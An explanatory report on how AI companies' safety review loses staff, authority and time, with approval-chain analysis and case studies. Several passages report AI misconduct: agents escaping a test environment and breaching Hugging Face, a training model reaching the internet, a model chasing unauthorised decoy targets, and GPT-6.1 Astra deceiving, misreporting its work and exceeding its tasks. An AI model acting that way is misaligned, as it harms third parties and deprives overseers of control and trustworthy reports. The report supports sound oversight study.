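# How safety and ethics review in AI companies loses staff, authority and time, and how review boards put off hard questions

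## What safety and ethics review in an AI company consists of

Safety and ethics review is the work an AI company does, before and after it releases a system, to find out what harm the system could cause and decide whether to go ahead. These harms range from biased decisions about people to helping someone carry out a cyberattack. An *oversight team* is the staff whose job is to find and reduce harm from the company's AI systems, whether the company calls the team safety, ethics, responsible AI or preparedness. A *review board* is a group that meets to judge whether the company may train a system further, use it internally or release it. A *launch gate* is a point where a system must wait until a named person or board approves it.

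A safety team or review board can keep its name and its meetings after it has stopped affecting what the company ships, so a director or regulator learns little from knowing that one exists. It is more useful to know who reviews a system, when they see it, and what they can do about what they find.

### One model, from training to release

*Path to Astra* (2026), by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes in some detail how one model passed through review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work of review into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Other companies divide it differently, but the rough sequence is common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists tests during training, before deployment and after deployment among the features that company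 policies share.

The people who build a model are its first reviewers because they see odd behaviour first, and later reviewers depend heavily on what the builders write down and pass on. Review can also stop work at this stage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened network controls and monitoring. It held back one large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today, in *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The requirements acted as a launch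 gate in the middle of training, and the default (what happens while the question is open) was to wait.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and has not claimed to meet it.

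The next step is measurement, which is mostly the central oversight team's job. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, every model in scope goes through automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI weighs the results together with slower evidence, such as outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its failures. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, so the test could not show how much more the model could do. OpenAI also worried that some of the test material had leaked into training, so it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then set the model to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded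 that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. That document is a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that says which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, even for a model it has no plans to release.

Internal use carries a different risk, that the model will do something nobody authorised. OpenAI tested for this by placing decoy targets around very hard tasks. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI says the figures describe behaviour only under test conditions.

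Before the release decision, somebody has to put together the results from the builders, the oversight team and outside red-teamers. At OpenAI, a cross-functional board (leaders from different departments) makes a recommendation, executives approve or reject it, and a committee of directors oversees the decisions. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An auditor should ask for this document first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but does not say which body reached that conclusion or whether anyone disagreed.

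Review continues after release. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, widen access later, and use automatic monitors that can halt a task. It also promised further test results in the *system card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

### What counts as weakening

People argue endlessly about whether a company "takes safety seriously". Three narrower things leave records that someone can check:

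- **Staff relative to the work.** How many people review, set against how many systems they have to review and how hard each one is. Staff lists and launch calendars show this.
- **Decision rights.** Whether reviewers can advise on, block, approve or reverse a launch. Policies describe the right, and minutes show whether anyone used it.
- **Time before launch.** The working days between the moment reviewers receive the version that the company means to release and the release itself.

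Under this definition, review weakens when it loses staff, authority or time. A board with plenty of all three can still be timid or wrong, and none of the measures would show this.

A company can also weaken its review without cutting anything. Suppose an oversight team has 12 people who each work 220 days a year, and together they cover 24 launches, or 110 reviewer-days per launch. The next year the company hires six more reviewers and triples its launches to 72. The company can truthfully announce record investment in safety because the team has grown by half, but each launch now gets only 55 reviewer-days. A review board's authority can shrink in the same way. A board that meets every two weeks can hear only a limited number of cases, so as submissions multiply, the company sends the routine ones to lower levels or back to the product team. This may be sensible, but it means the board's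 veto covers a smaller share of launches.

Faster development makes this worse. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A launch review triggered only by new training runs would miss those improvements. OpenAI's answer is automated testing that keeps pace, alongside deeper checks by experts. This is partly convincing, because reviewers with good tools get through more work, so counting staff alone overstates the decline. After reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But as Astra shows, once a model tops the automated test, the company needs people to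 build a new one and experts to probe the system by hand, and both take time.

### Why review can exist and change little

Critics of company ethics work often call it *ethics washing*, meaning that the company adopts principles, boards and the vocabulary of ethics mainly to look responsible, and changes its conduct little. The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motive, and few companies record that they set up a board for appearances.

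An older explanation from sociology doesn't depend on bad motives. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that schools, hospitals and firms keep offices and procedures that have little to do with how the work gets done because law, professions and public opinion expect them. Meeting those expectations brings trust and resources, whether or not it improves the work. But general rules conflict with the demands of particular jobs, and close inspection would mostly document the organisation's own inconsistencies. The organisation therefore lets its formal structure and daily work drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and people solve the real problems informally. In their example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

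Meyer and Rowan think most participants act in good faith. Trustees, accreditors and government agencies help to keep the arrangement going because they also tend to accept credentials at face value. The equivalent in an AI company would be a board that counts the reviews it has completed without anyone tracking how many launches it has changed.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies the concept of decoupling to AI ethics work and finds some reason for hope. Where nobody is accountable for turning principles into results, a determined employee may have the discretion to put a symbolic commitment into practice. This kind of review is fragile because it ends when the employee leaves.

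Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, adds a third explanation. *Ethics suppression* occurs when a company sets up real review, perhaps sincerely, but the review loses influence under competitive pressure. Deadlines shorten, reviewers can only advise, responsibility is scattered across legal, policy, security and product departments, and staff have no effective way to raise concerns. Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing by focusing on reviewers' authority rather than the company's sincerity. Suppression is harder to separate from decoupling, and Frimpong builds on Meyer and Rowan, but suppression also describes how review weakens over time and identifies a cause.

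The evidence for that cause is thin. Frimpong's is a single-author qualitative study of public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, with no interviews or internal records, and Frimpong states these limits plainly. Frimpong also chose companies that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies, so the study has no company under light competition to compare them with. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still read the case as a sign that mature review remains exposed to the same pressure. It is hard to see what a company in this sample could have done to count against the theory. Ethics suppression is a useful term, but it is best treated as a hypothesis.

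Someone with access to a company's records could test this hypothesis, though a single year's minutes would not be enough. If a board stopped or changed several launches in its early years and then almost none once rivals began to release faster, suppression is a good explanation. If it never changed a launch, even in quiet times, decoupling or ethics washing is a better explanation, and only evidence of what the founders intended could distinguish between those two.

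### From ethics boards to frontier safety frameworks

Companies began publishing AI principles and convening ethics boards around 2018, the year Google published its AI Principles. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that the council was to meet four times that year and consider issues such as military work, unequal outcomes from algorithms and the use of AI by authoritarian states. Within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

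The job of Google's AI ethics council was to provide recommendations, as Reuters noted in *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019). It was to give advice four times a year, so it was never going to decide whether a product could launch. The outcry was about who sat on the council, and some of the criticism came from Google's own employees. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies will not tolerate ethical scrutiny, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

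Responsible AI teams inside the companies did much of the practical work. According to Frimpong, Microsoft had a Responsible AI Standard and formal review processes before the recent surge in AI deployment, while Google spread ethical oversight across engineering, policy, legal, product and research.

AI companies began adopting frontier safety frameworks in 2023, after METR proposed what it called Responsible Scaling Policies. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and created a dedicated team and an advisory board with it. These frameworks are far more specific than the early principles, because they name capabilities, set safeguards for them and commit the company to halt development under stated conditions.

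Frontier safety frameworks also cover a narrower range of harms. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A hiring tool that scores older applicants lower would fall far below that threshold, so a company can follow a demanding framework and still have almost no review of ordinary unfairness.

By 2026 such frameworks also served a legal purpose. OpenAI wrote this one to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The frameworks keep changing, so anyone judging a past launch needs the version that applied on the day of the launch. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal article *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

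### What outsiders can know, and how it misleads

Interview studies give the closest view of daily work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), researchers interviewed 25 ethics workers and observed industry workshops and training programmes. Such studies can show how a reviewer persuades a reluctant product team, which policy documents don't show. But the people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse, and ethics workers are not neutral about whether ethics work gets enough support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of such research, describes teams as severely understaffed, but this description largely reflects the views of people on those teams. Product managers might describe the same staffing differently.

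A leaked document can establish a date or exact wording that the company would never have released. But the person who leaks it chooses what to leak, and readers can easily mistake a draft that nobody adopted for a decision.

Some court records are stronger evidence than others. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged some 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are an opponent's claims, and his lawyers chose them to win the case. Internal emails handed over under a court order, or testimony under oath, would deserve much more weight, although each side still selects what the judge sees.

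Company statements are often the only source for internal numbers. A framework records what the company intends to do, not what it did before a particular launch. Statements against the company's interest deserve more trust than reassurances, but telling them apart takes some care. OpenAI's disclosure that it had paused training is an admission. The 56% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the older model and makes the new one look better, though it can be mistaken for an admission.

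Resignations are public and dated, and a person who gives up a good job over a safety dispute probably believes what they say about it. But a resignation proves only that the team lost a member. To judge whether the team also lost influence, we need to know what that person had asked for and what the company did about it. People who leave quietly, or who stay and disagree, don't appear in the public record. Frimpong's account of safety and ethics departures at Google and OpenAI relies on published reports, so it lacks whatever those reports left out.

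Outside assessors with internal access avoid some of these problems but face others. Apollo Research and three other organisations signed agreements with OpenAI for this kind of access in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes terms that Apollo published. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

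Several accounts that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate origins. Ten articles that repeat the same anonymous employee's claim count as one source. A launch date that appears in both a system card and an email produced under court order is much harder to dismiss.

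## Finding out who can stop a launch

To find out who can stop a launch, an auditor has to draw the approval chain for one product and check it against what happened when somebody objected. A list of committees shows only who takes part in the decision.

### Drawing the chain and testing it

Start with one system and one date, because the chain for a public release may differ from the chain for a training run or for internal use. List every person or body that sees the decision on its way up, from the product team's own reviewers to the directors. Include any partner company that holds its own copy of the model. Then write down the strongest decision right that each of them has:

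- A body that can *advise* gives its view, and the decision-maker may go ahead regardless.
- A body that can *block* stops the launch by objecting. If it stays silent, the launch goes ahead.
- A body that can *approve* has to agree before the launch goes ahead. If it stays silent, the launch waits.
- A body that can *reverse* undoes a decision that somebody else has already made.

When time is short, a right to approve a launch gives reviewers more power than a right to block it. Suppose they receive the final version on Friday for a Monday launch. Reviewers whose approval is required can decline to sign until they have finished, while those who can only block the launch have to find grounds for an objection over the weekend. A right to reverse a launch is weaker still for some products, because directors can order a company to switch off a chatbot but can't recall a model that strangers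 have already downloaded.

The chart should also have columns for who appoints and removes each body's members and who can rewrite the rules it applies. A committee's veto over an executive is weaker than the policy suggests if that executive picks the committee's members every year.

The finished chart records what ought to happen, and real disputes show whether it does. The questions for each dispute are whether the review body was asked early enough to change the launch, whether it objected, and whether the objection held. A courtesy call the night before the press release is too late. An objection can be a request for more tests or a condition that the product team hasn't met. It holds if the launch waits until the team meets it or the reviewers withdraw it for reasons they write down.

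If a board has never refused anything, it is hard to tell from its decisions whether it can stop a launch. Product teams may be fixing problems early because they expect a refusal, or the board may be approving whatever it receives. An auditor should ask for the minutes and also for drafts that teams withdrew or changed before the meeting, because those drafts help show which is happening.

### The chain at OpenAI

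OpenAI has published its approval chain in some detail. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a cross-functional board called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. For each release the framework covers, the group can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

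Every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group then goes to what OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision. OpenAI specifies that Leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster", so the group's formal role is advisory. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, which it may renew, and appoints the chair, who settles any final decision the group has to make.

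This design is defensible because one identifiable person answers for the decision, and a group that isn't harmed by delay can't hold up a product indefinitely for weak reasons. The same clause lets an executive stop a launch without waiting for a meeting. But it gives the group no way to delay a launch when the chief executive wants to proceed.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership and is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024 OpenAI also said that the committee and the board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI reported that the committee reviewed the criteria and test results used to judge whether o1, an early reasoning model, was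 fit for release.

Directors can reverse a decision only if they hear about it. When OpenAI announced the advisory group in December 2023, it said the group would review all reports and send them "concurrently" to Leadership and the board, according to ETV Bharat. In the 2025 text, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports "as necessary". Directors who have to ask for a report must first know there is something to ask about. OpenAI may still send them everything, and a director could check by comparing the dates on which Leadership and the committee received the papers for a recent launch.

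In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and took a seat on the committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, which he described as subjective beliefs. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. His appointment makes it more likely that someone on the committee will spot a weak argument, but it does not change the committee's rights.

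OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and under the *Frontier Governance Framework* its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. For details of how launch decisions work, however, OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't mention the Irish board. A European regulator should ask whether the Irish directors have ever considered a launch before it happened.

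The column for who can rewrite the rules is important at OpenAI because Leadership decides on changes to the *Preparedness Framework* under the standard process, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation. If a rule would stop an executive's launch, that executive can therefore approve a change to the rule. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

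OpenAI's 2025 safety rules required it to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on 18 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. An auditor should ask who had approved the wording that applied on the day of the designation. The auditor should also check job titles. The head of preparedness is among those who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded that team, which OpenAI disputes.

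### Wording that leaves review optional

In November 2026 OpenAI described how it decides whether its protections are sufficient at each stage from training to release. It wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, wording that, read literally, makes both steps optional.

The November post can be read more generously. A blog post summarises policy and doesn't replace it, and the 2025 framework lists reviewing each release in scope among the advisory group's responsibilities. But the post also covers training and internal use, on which the framework is less definite. There the group has discretion over when to ask for deeper tests of a model that may be near the Critical level, and the release procedure doesn't make clear whether the group must see every decision to keep training. "May" could accurately describe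 a process in which some of those decisions never reach the group.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company "may solicit" input from outside experts, and that advice from them and the advisory group informs its justification for accepting a risk "as available and appropriate". It also says that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, without naming an approver in that sentence.

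None of this shows that OpenAI skips reviews. Companies use flexible wording because they can't foresee every case, and their lawyers have good reason to avoid promises that a routine software update would break. An auditor can mark each "may", each "as appropriate" and each approval that doesn't name an approver, then ask for a list of the past year's decisions that didn't go to the review body. If the company can't produce the list, nobody there knows how often the review is skipped.

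An employee can do some of this without special authority. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI staff request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. If the summary is dated after the launch, it is worth asking why.

### The chains at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

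Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave launch decisions under its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who administers the policy. They decided together whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as responsible scaling officer. He has the standing to resist a chief executive, but he also has a founder's interest in the company's success. The chart should list both the chief executive and the officer as approvers, and an auditor should ask what happens when they disagree.

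Under the 2025 arrangement, Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects some of the directors, so it can influence a launch indirectly by changing the board, which can replace the chief executive, but this takes far longer than a launch. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so the 2025 arrangement needs checking against the current text.

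Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, could release a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to such a level. This is stronger on paper than OpenAI's arrangement, because a launch could not go ahead if the council gave no answer. Its strength in practice depends on which council met and who sat on it, and the list of examples doesn't specify either.

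Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, gave the decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates. The chart should name the delegate, because a vice president and a manager three levels down would have very different chances of delaying a major product. Under Meta's framework, from the same month, reviewers from several disciplines examined the remaining risk and advised a leadership team, which could then approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

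According to these documents, insiders make the final launch decision at all five companies, and no outside body has to agree first. This is normal in business, and outsiders would often know too little to decide well. But it means readers can't tell from the written approval chains how reviewers fare when the people above them want to launch.

### Four cases in which authority failed or was in dispute

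Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser, and the board voted eight to four against it. Its members understood that Axon might go ahead anyway and were working out what controls a trial would need.

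On 2 June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a proposal to station Taser drones in schools. The board had reviewed the much smaller police trial but had no proper chance to review this proposal. Within days, Smith paused the project and nine board members resigned. Smith replied that the drone was an idea, far from being a product, and that he regretted that the members had left before the company could address their questions.

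Axon's board had the same right to advise in 2019 and in 2022. Management accepted its advice on face recognition in 2019, but in 2022 the chief executive went against its advice on drones because he felt strongly that he should act. The later pause followed public criticism as well as the members' protests, so it is hard to credit to the board's formal role.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 with an early form of GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in some results from a model that became GPT-4, and that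 the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The joint board never had the chance to say no. Microsoft had the model and the users, so approval depended on Microsoft remembering, or choosing, to ask. This can easily happen with small tests, because the people running them may not think of them as launches. A technical control that withholds the model from users until somebody records an approval would be more reliable than a rule alone, and an auditor can check whether the control exists.

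At Google, the dispute was over what reviewers were supposed to decide. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran the responsible innovation group, changed their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai said instead that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should proceed. She passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with added safeguards and disclaimers.

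Outsiders would need to see both versions of the document to judge which was more accurate. But even by Gennai's account, calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' right to recommend for or against it, although the public would be using it. An auditor should ask who decides that something is an experiment, and whether that person also wants it released. Keeping the reviewers' original text next to the edited version also helps, because the final decision-maker can then see what changed.

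OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, the strongest power in any of these cases. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft offered Altman and his colleagues a new research team, and investors pushed for his return. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November with a mostly new board.

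The dispute was about Altman's candour, and no particular launch was at stake. People often describe it as a safety board losing to commercial interests, but the evidence doesn't go that far. An internal memo at the time ruled out "malfeasance", and a later investigation by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in 2024 that he had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

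If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the board had no say over that launch, a year before the crisis, because nobody asked it. When the directors dismissed Altman, they had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and almost all the staff sided with him. Because using that power put the whole company at risk, it is a poor way to delay one product by a month. The right to reverse a particular launch is much easier to use, provided the directors hear about the launch in time.

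### The work OpenAI stopped in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

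OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident.

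A review before release would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. For this kind of harm, the chart has to include whoever approves a test environment and whoever can shut down a run in the middle of the night.

Besides pausing training, OpenAI initially kept a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, the Free Press Journal reported. Constantin puts the ongoing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Two managers, Amelia Glaese and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, explained the changes to the press. OpenAI said that the breach was only part of the reason and that it was tightening its standards as its models grew more capable.

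A second stop came in September. On the 20th, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service (the system that turns website names into network addresses). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that automatic monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began examining the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

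This was a great improvement on July, when OpenAI heard about the problem from the victim. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through the new monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and could design the monitoring to catch it. The September alert is better evidence, though it concerns a single event.

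OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. According to IT之家, the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own off switch. With such a system, a company could give an on-call engineer more practical power to stop work than its advisory board has. Whether it does depends on who may issue the command, since an engineer who must first reach a vice president will need much longer than 35 seconds.

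In the third case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision and said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

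The public explanations don't show whether a review board stopped any of this work or management did. The people who explained the decisions were all managers, and Rai's report on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions no review board. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended each stop and Leadership may have agreed, or Leadership may have acted alone, as its rules allow. A recommendation from the group dated before Leadership's decision would distinguish these two possibilities.

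The three stops are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's management will halt work even when that hurts the company. Shelving a flagship model shortly before the company's developer conference was expensive and embarrassing, and a company interested only in appearances could have released a restricted version. The stops are much weaker evidence about the authority of reviewers. No public account describes a reviewer who wanted to stop and an executive who wanted to continue, so we can't tell from the stops who would have won. OpenAI was also under intense outside scrutiny after July, and its managers might weigh the same test results differently under less scrutiny.

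The table applies the three questions to each case and counts Axon's two drone proposals as separate cases. For OpenAI's 2026 decisions, "the body" means the Safety Advisory Group.

| Case | Was the body asked beforehand? | Did it say no? | Did the no hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon: face recognition on body cameras, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes; management accepted the advice |
| Axon: police trial of a Taser drone, 2022 | Yes | Yes, by eight votes to four | No; Axon announced a larger plan within weeks |
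| Axon: Taser drones in schools, 2022 | No proper review | Members objected | Axon paused after protests and public criticism |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No, as Microsoft later acknowledged | It had no chance to | Does not arise |
| Google: Bard, 2023 | Yes, though Google disputes what it asked | Two reviewers reportedly did | No; senior leaders approved a limited launch |
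| OpenAI's board: release of ChatGPT, 2022 | No, according to Toner | It had no chance to | Does not arise |
| OpenAI's board: removal of Altman, 2023 | The board acted on its own authority | Yes, to the chief executive; no launch was at stake | For five days |
| OpenAI: training pause announced in August 2026 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Work stopped; managers explained why |
| OpenAI: 11-day halt, September 2026 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Work stopped after an automatic alert and human review |
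| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | OpenAI shelved the release; the head of safety systems explained why |

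## Counting safety staff and reading reorganisations

The right to delay a launch is of little use to reviewers if there are too few of them to examine the system. Companies rarely publish how many reviewers they have, and a figure such as "60 people working on safety" can include people with different jobs.

### Who counts as a reviewer

Suppose a company announces that figure, and an auditor asks what each of the 60 people did last quarter:

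| Staff | People | Share of time spent reviewing launches | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch reviewers | 10 | All of it | 10 |
| Researchers developing safety methods for future systems | 20 | A tenth | 2 |
| Product engineers who also run safety tests | 25 | A fifth | 5 |
| Policy staff who deal with governments | 5 | None | 0 |

The company has the equivalent of 17 full-time reviewers. Its announcement was accurate, because research on future systems is also safety work, but more than two-thirds of its safety effort goes to work other than checking launches.

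The 25 product engineers may spend a fifth of their time on safety tests over a year but none of it in the fortnight before a launch, when their managers want them to fix bugs. The annual average would not show this, so the auditor should ask how much testing they did just before the last few launches.

Headcount also treats people as interchangeable. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. At about the same time, in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI could restore its headcount within months by filling the four vacancies, but the replacements wouldn't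 know what had gone wrong in the previous 12 launches. It helps to record each reviewer's specialism and years in the job next to the total, because a team of 17 with nobody able to test for biological weapons risks would still lack that skill after hiring three more policy analysts.

### Setting staff against the work

User numbers are usually the easiest measure of workload to find, and they produce dramatic ratios. If a chatbot grows from 100 million weekly users to 1.2 billion while its review staff doubles from 20 to 40, the number of users per reviewer rises sixfold, from 5 million to 30 million.

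This ratio is a reasonable measure of workload for staff who handle incidents but a poor one for staff who review launches. Testing whether a chatbot will give bomb-making instructions takes as long for a product with a million users as for one with a billion, because a tester has to find a flaw only once and the fix protects every user. The number of users matters much more after release. If one user in 10 million runs into a serious failure each week, the chatbot's growth takes the company from 10 cases a week to 120, and staff have to read the reports.

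Counting launches is better, provided each launch is weighted by difficulty. Suppose a routine change counts as one unit of work, and a major launch, such as an agent that can spend a customer's money, counts as 20. In one year the reviewers handle 40 routine changes and two major launches, or 80 units. The next year they handle 40 routine changes and six major launches, or 160 units. Launches have risen by about 10%, but the workload has doubled. The company can base the weights on how long past reviews took. It should set them before the year starts. Otherwise a manager could hide a staffing gap by reclassifying a few major launches as routine.

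Reviewers also need computing power, because testing a large model means running it many thousands of times. A team of 40 that waits behind product teams for chips may get less done than a team of 20 with its own supply. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

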